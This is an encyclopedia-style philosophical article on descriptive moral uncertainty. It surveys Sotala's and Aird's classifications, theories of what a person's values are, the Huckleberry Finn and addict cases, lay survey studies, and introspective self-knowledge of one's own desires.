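# Descriptive moral uncertainty: not knowing what one's own values are

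## What descriptive moral uncertainty is

Descriptive moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which description of one's own present values is accurate. A person who has it still makes moral judgements every day and acts on many of them, but she does not see the mental processes that produce those judgements, so she can be unsure which values they reflect. Kaj Sotala's *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* (2012), a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, introduced the term.

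Suppose a woman calls herself a utilitarian. She believes the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. A friend asks her to imagine a runaway train heading for five people. She can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. She says she would throw the switch. The friend then asks her to imagine standing on a footbridge above the track, next to a very large man whose body is the only thing heavy enough to stop the train. If she pushes him off, he dies and the five live. She immediately says she wouldn't push him. But in both cases one person would die instead of five, and someone who counts only wellbeing has no obvious reason to treat them differently, so she begins to wonder what she actually values.

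Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories in which the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. In the rival family, deontology, people have duties and prohibitions to respect, and a better result does not by itself make it right to break one. The woman's refusal on the footbridge looks deontological. It is also a moral intuition, a moral judgement that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that led to it. Her verdict on the switch may well be an intuition too, one that happens to agree with her theory.

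Philosophers have worked on such cases for decades, with a different aim. Philippa Foot began with a trolley driver whose brakes fail, and Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a passer-by at a switch. Thomson wanted to know why the passer-by may turn the trolley away from five people and toward one, when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy young man to get organs for five dying patients. One idea she tries is Kant's, that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. On her precise version, an agent uses the one to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had the one vanished just beforehand. The surgeon could not save his patients without the young man's body, but the passer-by could save the five even if the side track were empty, and so does not use the man on it.

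In Thomson's loop variant, the side track curves back to the five, so the trolley would reach them if the man's body did not stop it. The passer-by therefore needs the man there to save the five. Thomson thinks the passer-by may still turn the trolley, since an extra bit of track can hardly make a major moral difference, and she concludes that her first account of using people was too simple.

Thomson asks what makes the cases morally different. The woman who would not push can use the same cases to examine her own values. Several descriptions fit her two answers. She may value only wellbeing, and have flinched. She may value wellbeing within the limits of a rule against using people. Or she may be repelled by killing with her own hands. On the second description she should refuse to turn the trolley in the loop case, and on the other two she should turn it. She may not know which she would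 do, and finding out would teach her something about values she already had.

### Doubt about which theory is true

Most writing on moral uncertainty concerns a different doubt, in which a person does not know what she morally ought to do and would still not know if she had all the ordinary facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money could do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. MacAskill and colleagues model such a person as having a credence, a degree of belief between zero and one, in each of several moral theories. Their default advice is to multiply how strongly each theory favours an option by the credence in that theory, add up the results for each option, and choose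 the option with the highest total.

A person can have either this doubt or the descriptive one without the other. The woman on the footbridge could be sure that utilitarianism is true, dismiss her refusal as a lapse, and still be unsure what she values as a matter of psychology. Michael Aird, in *Value uncertainty* (2020), reports something close to this in his own case. He roughly identifies as a classical utilitarian, but he also finds that he values things other than whatever maximises wellbeing. Conversely, a person could know exactly what her values are and wonder whether they are the right ones to have.

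Sotala uses "descriptive" to refer to describing one's own values. The word can mislead because MacAskill and colleagues use it for doubts about ordinary facts, such as how many children a net protects, and set those doubts aside.

### Sotala's three kinds

Sotala suspected that people who discussed moral uncertainty were mixing several conditions together, and he separated three.

He frames descriptive moral uncertainty as a question: what is the most accurate way of describing my values? He says people can put parts of their values into words but have no conscious access to the machinery underneath. His example, roughly like the woman on the footbridge, is someone who feels fairly sure that a mostly consequentialist system produces her moral intuitions but suspects that parts of her are better described as deontologist. He was thinking partly of artificial intelligence. Anyone who wants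 to build a machine that acts on human values needs a way to identify those values, and he calls descriptive uncertainty the classical question in that field.

He sees two ways to resolve it. One is to extract the mental machinery that produced the values, and the other is to build a moral reasoning system that arrives at the same values by some other process. These can be called extraction and reproduction, and it is possible to succeed at one without the other. Suppose an engineer built a device that answered every train case exactly as the woman would. The woman could learn her verdict on the loop variant by asking the device, but she might still be unable to say whether a rule against using people had anything to do with it, since the device could reach her answers in a completely different way than she does. Whether that counts as knowing her values depends on what she wanted the knowledge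 for. The device would be good enough for delegating a decision, but much less useful for explaining herself to her friend.

Epistemic moral uncertainty is uncertainty about whether one would revise one's values if one learned more about the world. In Sotala's deliberately silly example, people hate the eating of five-sided fruit and want to jail everyone who does it, but would change their minds if they found out that the fruit made people happier and did no harm. Such people may describe their present values perfectly well, but they lack knowledge about the fruit, and the remedy is to learn more about it.

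In the intrinsic kind, a person feels the pull of conflicting values that she really has, and no further fact decides between them. She might have to choose between loyalty to a friend and the common good, or between positive utilitarianism, which aims to increase happiness as well as reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. Sotala traces the conflict to different modules in the brain that generate different intuitions, and he calls the result a power struggle between parts of the mind. An argument could end the struggle if it were good enough to persuade most of the parts, and so could a change to the person that removed one "faction's" influence. But he notes that a person who knew for certain which faction to get rid of would not have the problem.

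One of Sotala's readers doubted that the third kind was a kind at all, and proposed calling it "not finished computing". The objection drew on drift-diffusion models, in which support for two options builds up in the brain, with random noise, until one of them crosses a threshold and a decision is made. Even if nothing favours either option, the noise alone will eventually carry the process over a threshold, so a conflict that never ends should be extremely rare. Sotala answered that such a model seems to predict only that the person will eventually act, and that someone can act and still be torn about whether it was right. That seems correct as far as it goes, since the models are about when people choose, and many people who have made a hard choice will recognise the state he describes. He also conceded that his evidence for lasting conflicts was mostly introspection, on which he put little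 weight, and that he was young and his own conflicts might yet resolve.

### What a degree of belief in a moral theory is about

Sotala wrote the post out of frustration with the existing literature. He had skimmed a thesis that offered methods for resolving moral uncertainty but, as far as he could find, never discussed what it means to have a "degree of belief" in an ethical theory. He thought nobody could say much of use about the idea until someone had reduced it to the level of cognitive algorithms.

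A forecaster who is 70 per cent sure of rain tomorrow is sure to that degree of something definite, because it will either rain or not. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Moral Uncertainty* (2021) describes a new technology that would let more people live, on another planet, with slightly less wellbeing than people have on Earth. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, would welcome it, while an average utilitarian would object that it lowers the average. Suppose someone says she is 70 per cent sure of the total view. The complaint is that, unlike with the forecast, it is unclear what she is 70 per cent sure of.

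If there are moral facts, she might mean that the total view is probably true. A reader suggested this interpretation to Sotala, who replied that one would still have to explain what it means for a moral theory to be true. If there are no moral facts, the number could stand for at least three things. It could be the probability that the total view better describes what she already values, or the probability that she would settle on it if she knew more. It could also measure how strongly she is drawn to the total view compared with its rival, which is not a probability. These readings match the three kinds, and they call for different responses. More study of population growth might change the second number but not the first.

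The complaint was fair for its time. Five years later, Bykvist (2017) still wrote in *Moral uncertainty* that philosophers had only very recently begun to address the nature of this uncertainty systematically. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Andrew Sepielli counts assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims among the three most serious worries about treating moral doubt like factual doubt.

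In a chapter on moral uncertainty, MacAskill and colleagues say that it poses no special difficulty if moral judgements are beliefs, because being fairly certain of a moral claim is then believing it to a fairly high degree. It is harder to explain if moral judgements are desires. How sure a person is of a moral claim and how much she thinks is at stake vary independently: she can be barely convinced that autonomy has great value and quite convinced that bodily pleasure has moderate value. A desire has only its strength, which cannot represent both. One possible solution is to let the strength of a desire represent importance and the strength of a desire to have that desire represent certainty. But if a demon threatened to harm a woman's family unless she desired to keep all her promises, she would strongly desire to have that desire without being any surer that she had reason to keep them.

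This answers half of Sotala's question. It explains what sort of mental state a degree of moral certainty could be, but not what the belief is about, which depends on one's view of moral facts. Descriptive uncertainty mostly avoids this problem. When the woman on the footbridge says she is 70 per cent sure that she is a consequentialist deep down, her belief is about her own mind. It can be true or false in the same way as the forecaster's, provided her mind is settled enough that one description fits it better than the others.

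### Aird's classification

Aird, writing on the same forum seven years later, used the term "value uncertainty" instead, so that people who reject moral facts could also use the idea. In his usage, the values can be one's own, another person's or a whole group's.

Aird's "present value uncertainty" is the closest thing to descriptive moral uncertainty, except that an observer is uncertain about someone else's values. He says several sets of values could explain the same behaviour, so the observer has a curve-fitting problem. A student who leaves her work to the last minute may value stress, or may just give too little weight to next week. Garry Kasparov lost to the chess computer Deep Blue, but nobody concludes that he values losing. A smoker may care more about cigarettes than about extra years of life, or may not know what cigarettes do. To infer values in these cases, the observer would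 also need to know about the person's rationality, abilities or beliefs. Some behaviour would reveal nothing about values even then, since people with very different values all breathe. Aird counts speech and conscious thoughts as behaviour too, including being unable to stop thinking about ice cream, and remarks that a person may face the same puzzle about herself. So the woman on the footbridge also has a curve-fitting problem. She has more data than her friend, but whether it is a different sort of data is a question about introspection.

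Informational value uncertainty concerns what a person's values would be if her knowledge or beliefs improved, and it closely matches Sotala's epistemic kind. Predictive value uncertainty concerns what she will value in future for any reason, including misinformation, old age and hormones. Idealised value uncertainty concerns what she would value after some process of learning and reflection, or which consistent set of values is closest to her present inconsistent ones. Aird admits that the key terms in this last definition are hard to specify.

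Aird also lists two conditions that people mistake for uncertainty. The first is what he calls value conflict. Dana values both the greatest welfare and absolute respect for rights, but she may spend years trying to work out which she "really" holds because she doesn't realize she holds both. The second is merely professed uncertainty. Eric is certain of his values but feigns doubt because he expects people to listen more readily to someone who seems open to persuasion.

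| The question | Sotala | Aird |
|---|---|---|
| Which description fits the person's values now? | Descriptive | Present |
| Would her values change if she knew more? | Epistemic | Informational |
| What will she value later, for whatever reason? | No separate kind | Predictive |
| What would she value after ideal reflection? | No separate kind | Idealised |
| Which of two values that she really has should win? | Intrinsic | Value conflict, a lookalike |
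| Is she only pretending to doubt? | Not discussed | Merely professed, a lookalike |

Sotala and Aird's real disagreement is about Dana. Sotala considers her trouble a form of moral uncertainty because she has to choose and does not know how. Aird replies, in effect, that there is nothing about her values for her to be uncertain of. Both descriptions of her are accurate and the dispute is partly verbal, though Aird's has the practical advantage of discouraging Dana from looking for a single value behind the two. "Intrinsic moral uncertainty" is still a usable name for her condition as long as nobody takes it to imply a hidden answer.

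The categories in both schemes overlap. Aird's Alan avoids refried beans because they look like sewage, but he would change his mind if he tasted them. It is unclear whether tasting them would change what Alan values or show him what he already valued. This is the distinction between epistemic and descriptive uncertainty, and Aird calls the line "somewhat fuzzy". Aird and Sotala also classify one case differently. Cameron cares about the wellbeing of his future self, then comes to accept that people do not keep the same identity over time. LessWrong writers call this an ontological crisis, in which a person's picture of the world changes and no longer contains something he valued. Aird classifies it as informational uncertainty because better beliefs trigger it, while Sotala thinks such crises are mostly intrinsic with an epistemic element. Sotala's view is more convincing, since discovering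 that there is no lasting self does not settle what Cameron should care about next.

### How the doubt feels and what lies underneath

A reader of Sotala's post asked whether he meant to classify moral conditions or how they feel. The two can differ. A person may feel that she knows her values and just cannot put them into words, when in fact two of her values conflict and no wording would help. She may feel a deep conflict that one more fact would resolve. Or she may feel certain, but change her mind as soon as she sees strong evidence.

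The reader proposed a list of conscious states and a list of underlying states. The conscious states are certainty, having no idea how to tackle the problem, feeling that one knows but cannot describe it, feeling short of information, and feeling that two values compete. The underlying states are a clear procedure for the problem, no answer at all, two or more systems that give different answers, and a real need for information. Difficulty with description appears only in the first list, because the process that generates a person's judgements does not describe itself. The difficulty arises only for the part of the person that tries to put the process into words.

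Sotala thought the extension could well be useful, and it changes what the footbridge case can show. When the woman says "I know what I value, I just can't state it", she is reporting a feeling, and any of the four states could underlie it. If she has a clear procedure, the right formulation exists and she might recognise it. If she is like Dana, every formulation will seem to leave something out. Her values might also be under-defined, with no answer to discover in certain cases. *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes replacing "moral uncertainty" with three concepts, one of which is under-defined values.

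Another reader reported that the more accurately he tried to describe his own moral thinking, the more exceptions and special cases he had to add. He blamed this partly on a failure of introspection and partly on Nature being "a crappy programmer". If he is right about Nature, an accurate description of a person's values may exist but be far too long and untidy for anyone to recognise as hers, a possibility that the lists do not quite capture.

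### Telling the kinds apart

A rough way to classify a person's moral doubt is to ask what would end it. If a better description of her own values would end it, the doubt is descriptive. If only more facts about the world outside her head would, it is epistemic. If neither would, it is intrinsic. This test doesn't rely on how the doubt feels, but someone has to guess what would end it, and the person's own guess may be poor.

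More facts will not help the woman on the footbridge, since the story already fixes who dies and who lives. (If she refused because she doubted that one man could stop a train, she was answering a different question, and her friend should ask again.) A better description of her values might help. If somebody suggests that she cares about wellbeing but will not use a person's death as a means, and she says at once that this is exactly right, her agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because people can warm to a flattering account of themselves. A better test is whether the description correctly predicts her answer to a case she has not yet considered. If she would turn the trolley in the loop variant, where the man's body stops it, the description is wrong as it stands and she needs another. Her doubt is descriptive as long as some description would get her answers right. After many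 failed attempts to find one, she would have reason to wonder whether she is in Dana's position instead.

Sotala gave a second example from his own life. He worked on reducing existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, and part of him thought this was plainly right. He also had strong negative utilitarian intuitions, which implied that the extinction of life would be good in the long run because it would end suffering. The conflict reduced his motivation, but he expected that changing jobs would only make him feel guilty about the work he had left. A better description of the conflict would not have helped, since he described both sides very clearly. Facts had some influence on his doubt. He thought humanity was unlikely to survive whatever anyone did, so he feared that his work was a waste of time more than that it was wrong. Yet a more hopeful forecast would have sharpened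 the conflict, because his work would then have made more difference to an outcome he was divided about. By this test, his doubt was intrinsic, if his account of himself was accurate.

Jean-Paul Sartre's famous example of a student is a hybrid case. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him and fight forces he thought evil. But his mother lived with him, and he was her only consolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes two readings of the case. On the first, he is unsure about consequences. He should go if he could be certain of making a difference to the defeat of the Germans, but if he would make hardly any difference, he should stay with his mother, whom he is almost sure to help. On the second, the two obligations have equal weight, and the consequences are irrelevant.

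The student's doubt could be partly epistemic and partly intrinsic. If he were told that he would spend the war filing papers, he would stay at home without much agony, and if he were told that his presence would decide a battle, he would leave. So part of his doubt is epistemic. Between those extremes there may be a range in which he knows just what he would accomplish and still cannot choose. His doubt there looks intrinsic, but it may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that not knowing which of two obligations prevails does not show that neither does. The student may have a definite rate at which he would trade his mother's comfort against the chance of a victory, without knowing what that rate is. In that case, his remaining doubt is descriptive.

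## What counts as a person's values

Sartre's student may have a definite rate at which he would trade his mother's comfort against the chance of a victory. This could be the rate at which he would actually choose, the rate at which he would like to choose, or the rate he judges to be right, and these may differ. Nobody can check a description of his values without first deciding which rate it describes. Philosophers have given several accounts of what counts as a person's values, and the choice between them matters most when what a person does conflicts with what they think.

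### Five accounts of valuing

On the simplest account, familiar from economics, a person's values are her dispositions to choose. She values wellbeing above a rule against killing if she would choose wellbeing whenever the two conflicted. Being wrong about one's values then means wrongly predicting one's own choices. A woman who calls herself a utilitarian but would not push a man off a footbridge to save five others is mistaken about her values, and someone who observed her choices for long enough could discover the mistake.

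Defining a person's values by their choices alone leaves out a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, but she also feels an urge for it, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it and judges it a good idea. If only her choices count, Nora can act against her values only through a slip of the hand or a mistake about what is in the pot. But most people think they act against their values fairly often.

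In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), which first appeared in a 1989 symposium, David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* summarises his account of valuing as desiring to desire something. Lewis had in mind a thoughtful addict who desires his high but hates having that desire. The addict values an ordinary sober day because that is what he wishes he wanted instead.

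On this account, a person is wrong about her values when she is wrong about which desires she wants to have. She may believe that she wants to want children when she only wants her parents to stop asking about grandchildren. The account must also be restricted to desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. Otherwise, the woman whom the demon threatened would count as valuing keeping her promises, even though she wants that desire only to protect her family.

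Gary Watson had already raised a difficulty for accounts of this kind in *Free Agency* (1975). A desire about desires is just another desire, and it is unclear why it should represent the person any more than her other desires do. Watson located a person's values in the judgements about what is good or worth doing that she would stand by when calm and honest with herself. She may not be moved by these judgements, and may strongly want things she considers worthless. In Watson's example, a squash player humiliated by a defeat wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but does not think it would be good to do so.

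Watson's account leaves less room for error than the others, since a person can usually find out what she judges good by calming down and asking herself. But she can still deceive herself, or mistake a rule she merely knows for one she holds. Michael Smith, in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), illustrates the second error with an example from Philippa Foot. Etiquette requires answering a third-person letter in the third person. Someone can recognise that rule without embracing it, that is, very roughly, without wanting to answer such letters that way.

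Smith also discusses people who judge something good but feel no pull towards it because of exhaustion, illness or despair. He thinks such a person still makes the judgement but is to that extent irrational. On Watson's original account, she still has all her values. Watson came to doubt this, and conceded in 1987 that people can fail to value what they judge valuable.

Harry Frankfurt, whose work on desires about desires Watson was criticising, later emphasised caring. A person who cares about something guides her conduct by it over time, feels its gains and losses as her own, and tries to sustain her desire for it if that desire starts to fade. Frankfurt describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she cannot. She may still think adoption would be best, but she was mistaken about how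 much she cared, and calm reflection beforehand might not have revealed this.

Samuel Scheffler's *Valuing* (2010) combines several of these elements. In his view, to value something for its own sake, a person must believe that it is good or worthy, be prone to various emotions about it, feel that those emotions are appropriate, and be ready to treat facts about it as reasons when she decides what to do. The belief alone is not enough, because people consider many things valuable without valuing them, as when someone agrees that birdwatching is a fine pursuit but never takes it up. On this account, a person can be wrong about her own values by mistaking one of these elements for all of them. For instance, she may think she values her local church because she still believes it is important, even though she no longer minds whether it closes.

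It is less clear that valuing something requires believing it is valuable. A man can treasure an ugly lamp that he admits is worthless. Scheffler could answer that the man does think it valuable, as a reminder of the aunt who left it to him. But if a similar answer is available in every case, the requirement rules nothing out.

### Huckleberry Finn and the unwilling addict

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft, and his conscience torments him as Jim gets closer to freedom. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell them the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he concludes that he was too weak to do right.

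Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), read this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's principles require him to give Jim up, and he has only a feeling to set against them. Bennett was glad that the feeling won, but he did not count it as a moral judgement. Nomy Arpaly disagreed in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck has spent a long time listening to Jim's hopes and fears, and has come to see him as a person much like himself, without ever putting it that way. This perception stops him from betraying Jim in the canoe. In her view, Huck deserves moral credit because he is responding to what makes the betrayal wrong, even though he doesn't recognise it as the reason.

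If Bennett is right, Huck describes his moral values correctly and fails to live up to them. If Arpaly is right, he acts on a moral concern that he leaves out of his description of himself.

The unwilling addict in Frankfurt's earlier work hates his addiction and fights it, but takes the drug anyway. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan describes living this way himself. He wanted not to use, and sincerely said so to himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals, but he kept using.

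| Values as | What Huck values | What the addict values |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to choose | Protecting Jim | The drug |
| Desires one desires to have | Turning Jim in, at least at first | Not using |
| Judgements of what is good | Turning Jim in | Not using |
| What one cares about | Jim | Not using |
| Scheffler's compound | The friendship, but not Jim's freedom | Not using |

Only the choice account implies that the addict values the drug. Its defenders can point out that he makes other choices, such as flushing away his supply or asking a friend to hold his money, but then they need a way to decide which choices reveal his values. They might discount whatever he does under a craving. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, make this harder to justify. They accept that an addict's brain differs importantly from other people's and that his desire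 for the drug takes on a life of its own. But they think this does not settle whether he can control what he does about that desire. People have little control over their perceptual systems but can still control how they act on what they see. If the addict keeps some control, taking the drug is partly his choice and therefore some evidence about his values.

The accounts are more evenly divided over Huck. On Watson's account, Bennett's answer is right unless Huck merely recognised the rules of his town without embracing them, and his guilt suggests that he embraced them at least to some degree. For Lewis, the answer depends on whether Huck wants to want to turn Jim in. After the canoe episode he blames himself for lacking the nerve, which suggests that he does. Later he writes a letter betraying Jim, tears it up and says "All right, then, I'll go to hell", which suggests that he has given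 up on becoming someone who would turn Jim in. On Scheffler's account, the answer depends on what Huck is supposed to value. He may well value the friendship, since he thinks Jim is a good friend, worries about him and treats his safety as a reason to act. But he doesn't value Jim's freedom, because he doesn't believe that it is good for Jim to be free.

The caring account implies that Huck values Jim and that the addict values staying clean. These verdicts may seem right because most readers approve of Jim's escape and of giving up drugs. Suppose another boy, whose parents taught him that slavery is evil, shares a raft with a man escaping it. When the armed men mention a reward, he gives the man up, and is ashamed afterwards. Like Huck, he has acted on impulse against his judgement, yet hardly anyone would say that the impulse showed what he really valued. A defender of caring can fairly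 reply that Huck's attachment to Jim lasts for months and the boy's greed lasts for a minute. But if the boy had craved money all his life and despised himself for it, many readers would still take his judgement to show what he valued. They may be using their own morals to decide which of his attitudes count as his values.

So the woman on the footbridge could be right about her values on one account and wrong on another. If she wants to predict what she would do in an emergency, she should consider her dispositions. Her judgements and what she cares about matter more if she wants to know what standards to hold herself to.

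### What a description of one's values would settle

How much an accurate description matters morally depends on what moral claims are. Smith and colleagues explain that three plausible ideas seem to conflict: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it, and motivation requires desire, which is distinct from belief. Some philosophers reject the first idea and treat moral judgements as expressions of attitude. Others reject the second and say that people want to do what they think right only because of how their parents raised them. Others reject the third and think that a belief can motivate without a separate desire. Dispositional theorists try to keep all three by treating moral beliefs as beliefs about what people would favour under suitable conditions.

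A subjectivist thinks that moral claims are about people's attitudes. On the crudest version, an act is right for someone if she approves of it, so an accurate description of her values would answer all her moral questions. Lewis's theory is also subjective, but it lets people be wrong about what is valuable, because value depends on what they would value under ideal conditions, which he takes to mean imagining the thing as fully as possible. Someone who knew her present values perfectly would still have to work out what she would value under those conditions, and who else is part of the "we" in his definition. Lewis admits that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that different things would have been values if people's dispositions had been different.

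A realist thinks that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone's attitudes are. On this view, an accurate description of the woman's values would tell her about her psychology, and it would be evidence about morality only if her judgements tend to track the moral facts. Sepielli distinguishes reporting a belief from expressing it. "I believe that Warren will win the election" reports a belief, and "Warren will win" expresses it. The report can be true even if Warren loses, just as "I value fairness" can be true even if fairness does not matter. Sepielli also argues that people normally decide what to do by thinking about the world, not their own beliefs. He adds that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he was very confident in the morality behind his crimes.

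Expressivists think that a moral claim expresses an attitude more like a desire than a belief. They can easily explain descriptive uncertainty, because which attitudes a person has is a factual question. It is harder for them to explain how someone can be unsure whether something is wrong. In *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002), Michael Smith objected that the strength of a desire cannot represent both certainty and importance.

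Sepielli replied in *Normative Uncertainty for Non-Cognitivists* (2012) by giving the attitude more structure. Roughly, to judge that stealing is wrong is to be in favour of blaming people for it. How strongly a person is in favour represents her certainty, and how much blame she favours represents how wrong she thinks stealing is. These can vary separately, so she can be weakly in favour of severe blame. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson argued that this does not work. One difficulty is that certainty has a maximum and people compare it across subjects. Someone can be exactly as sure that torture is wrong as that Paris is in France. It is not obvious that being in favour of something has a maximum, or that it belongs on the same scale as an ordinary belief.

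Theisen (2024) describes two other proposals in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*. Makins suggests that apparent moral uncertainty is ambivalence. Someone who hesitates over a trolley case wants both to limit deaths and to avoid killing. Robinson and Steele treat her as pursuing several objectives at once. The simplest form of their model cannot distinguish a person torn between two views from one certain that a compromise is right. Ambivalence is a good description of intrinsic moral uncertainty, but a poor description of someone who feels no conflict about eating meat and still thinks she might be mistaken.

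### From "I value X" to "I ought to promote X"

People often move from what they value to what they ought to do as if this were a single step.

1. I value friendship.
2. Whatever I value is good.
3. If something is good, I have a reason to promote it, that is, to bring about as much of it as I can.
4. Nothing outweighs that reason.
5. So I ought to promote friendship.

A person who thinks he values friendship could be wrong, and whether he is may depend on which account of values we use. If he sincerely judges friendship good but never calls his friends, Watson's original account implies that he values it, while the choice account implies that he doesn't.

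A crude subjectivist accepts the claim that whatever a person values is good, and a realist rejects it. Lewis would accept it only for what people would value under ideal conditions. The claim looks less plausible if the person values revenge. In an experiment with 251 lay participants, Theisen and James Andow found that participants did not excuse wrongdoers on the grounds that they held false moral views, which suggests that lay people don't think sincerity excuses much.

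Thomas Scanlon's work suggests an objection to the claim about promoting. A person who values friendship is loyal to the friends he has. If he betrayed one to create two friendships elsewhere, people would reasonably doubt that he understood friendship. *What Would Lewis Do?* finds a related tension in Lewis, who thought consequentialism "all wrong as everyday ethics" but on whose theory of rational choice agents should maximise expected value. The two views are compatible if an agent can value his own loyalty as well as the amount of friendship in the world, but then maximising value need not mean promoting friendship in general.

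Finally, a promise, somebody's rights or a sick mother's needs can outweigh a reason to promote friendship. Even if nothing outweighs that reason, the "ought" it gives the man depends on what he happens to value. In an example of Foot's that Smith and colleagues discuss, someone who wants to go home should catch the noon train, but only for as long as he wants to go home. He should not be cruel, whatever he wants. The man's "ought" looks like the one about the train. It may be all he needs for planning his life, but it is not yet a moral requirement.

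### What lay people take moral doubt to be about

Most philosophers who write about decisions under moral uncertainty seem to assume realism. Theisen tested whether other people share this assumption. First, he and Markus Germar checked whether people separate doubt about facts from doubt about values. They asked 265 people to describe a moral doubt of their own and then rate statements about it, such as "I am unsure which moral view I should adhere to". They used factor analysis to look for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and found two groups about facts (missing information and unclear consequences) and one about values.

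Then 402 other participants each rated eight invented scenarios, in which the researchers varied how certain the facts were and how sharply values conflicted. The data again supported the three groups, but people partly mixed the two sorts of doubt. Making the facts uncertain raised ratings of missing information by 1.36 points on a seven-point scale, and making the values conflict raised them by 0.82 points. When the researchers controlled for how sure people felt overall, the effect of uncertain facts fell to 0.36 points and the effect of conflicting values nearly disappeared.

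Theisen then ran two studies, with 182 and 183 participants, on what people think someone is unsure of when they have doubts about values. He asked participants to imagine someone who was uncertain about a question, such as whether it is morally acceptable for a state to limit immigration, and to choose the best interpretation of that uncertainty. The answers below are for issues that participants themselves classed as moral.

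| What the person is uncertain about | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| The objectively correct answer | 20.2% | 11.8% |
| The answer their society accepts | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| Their own view | 22.9% | 37.7% |
| No fact, only conflicting feelings or attitudes | 34.8% | 16.6% |

The realist answer was the least popular in both studies, though participants who gave realist answers to separate questions about the nature of morality chose it more often than others did. In the second study, the most common choice was uncertainty about one's own view, which is close to descriptive moral uncertainty.

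The exact percentages deserve little weight. The share of participants choosing the answer about conflicting feelings fell by half after Theisen reworded it to say that the uncertainty was not about which answer was correct. The participants came largely from German university mailing lists, with average ages of 25 and 29, and had to choose among four fixed answers. Some may have been thinking about the effects of immigration rather than its morality. But Theisen points out that this would have made the realist answer look more popular than it was, so its low ranking is probably accurate for similar people.

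In the second study, Theisen also asked participants how they would reduce such uncertainty if it were their own. For moral issues, the most common answer was to reflect on one's own views (35.6 per cent), followed by listening to experts (33.3 per cent), listening to opinions from society (19.0 per cent) and following a gut feeling (8.9 per cent). The remaining 3.2 per cent of answers were that nothing deliberate would help.

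## How people come to know what they value

Theisen's participants most often chose reflecting on their own views as the remedy for doubt, but philosophers disagree about what such reflection involves. A person might be reporting a view she already held, forming one on the spot, or inferring her view from evidence about herself, much as a friend would. Most of the philosophical work is about beliefs and desires, and how well it applies to values depends on what values are.

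Alex Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* distinguishes two kinds of access that people may have to their own minds. Access is privileged if people are more likely to be right about their own minds than about other people's, and peculiar if they can learn about their own minds in a way that nobody else can use. Jim can know that he wants tea without watching what he does, but to learn that Pam wants coffee he has to watch her or ask. Someone can have peculiar access without much privileged access. For example, a man may have a private way of telling whether he is anxious and still be a worse judge of it than his wife. Introspection is learning about one's own mind through peculiar access, so being able to introspect their values would not show that people are good at it.

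### Looking at the world instead of the mind

Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the same things as someone who is asked whether there will be one. She thinks about armies and alliances, not about her own mind. Philosophers call this transparency. Byrne turns it into a rule: if something is so, believe that you believe it. A woman who thinks it is raining and follows the rule concludes that she believes it is raining. She is right about her belief even if the rain has stopped, because she could not have reasoned from the premise that it is raining without believing it. The rule only works for oneself, since the fact that there is a coin in Byrne's pocket is no reason to think that someone else believes there is.

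Desires are harder, since people often want things to be different from how they are. Byrne suggests considering what is desirable, in the ordinary sense of pleasant or excellent. Suppose a companion asks him whether he wants to eat at the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the trip, decides that the Indian restaurant is better, and says he wants to go there.

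Byrne settles on the rule that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it. He rejects the more obvious rule, that you want the best option, for two reasons. First, it misses other things you want. Even if Indian food is the best option, he might be delighted to eat sushi too, and know it. Second, the best option may be something you don't want to do. He might dislike both cuisines and his companion, who will refuse to publish his poetry if he cancels. Going to the Indian restaurant is then the best thing to do, but he still doesn't want to go.

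This rule would be useless if "desirable" just meant "desired", because a person would have to know her desires before she could apply it. Byrne replies that people rarely consult their desires when they weigh an option. For example, someone deciding whether to join a discussion in the department lounge wonders whether his remarks will win applause or embarrass him, rather than whether he wants to join in.

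Unlike the rule for beliefs, the rule for desires can give a wrong answer. Byrne imagines lying miserably on a sofa. He knows that a bike ride by the river would be pleasant and would cheer him up, but he does not want to go. He thinks such cases are unusual, and that in this one he would not be misled into believing that he wanted to go. He knows that he intends to stay on the sofa even though there is nothing good about staying there, and he reasons that he would be cycling if he really wanted to.

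Jordi Fernández defended a similar view in *Desire and Self-Knowledge* (2007), but without the inference. He thinks judging something valuable simply causes a person to believe she wants it. He also allows a second way for her to learn of desires for things she does not value.

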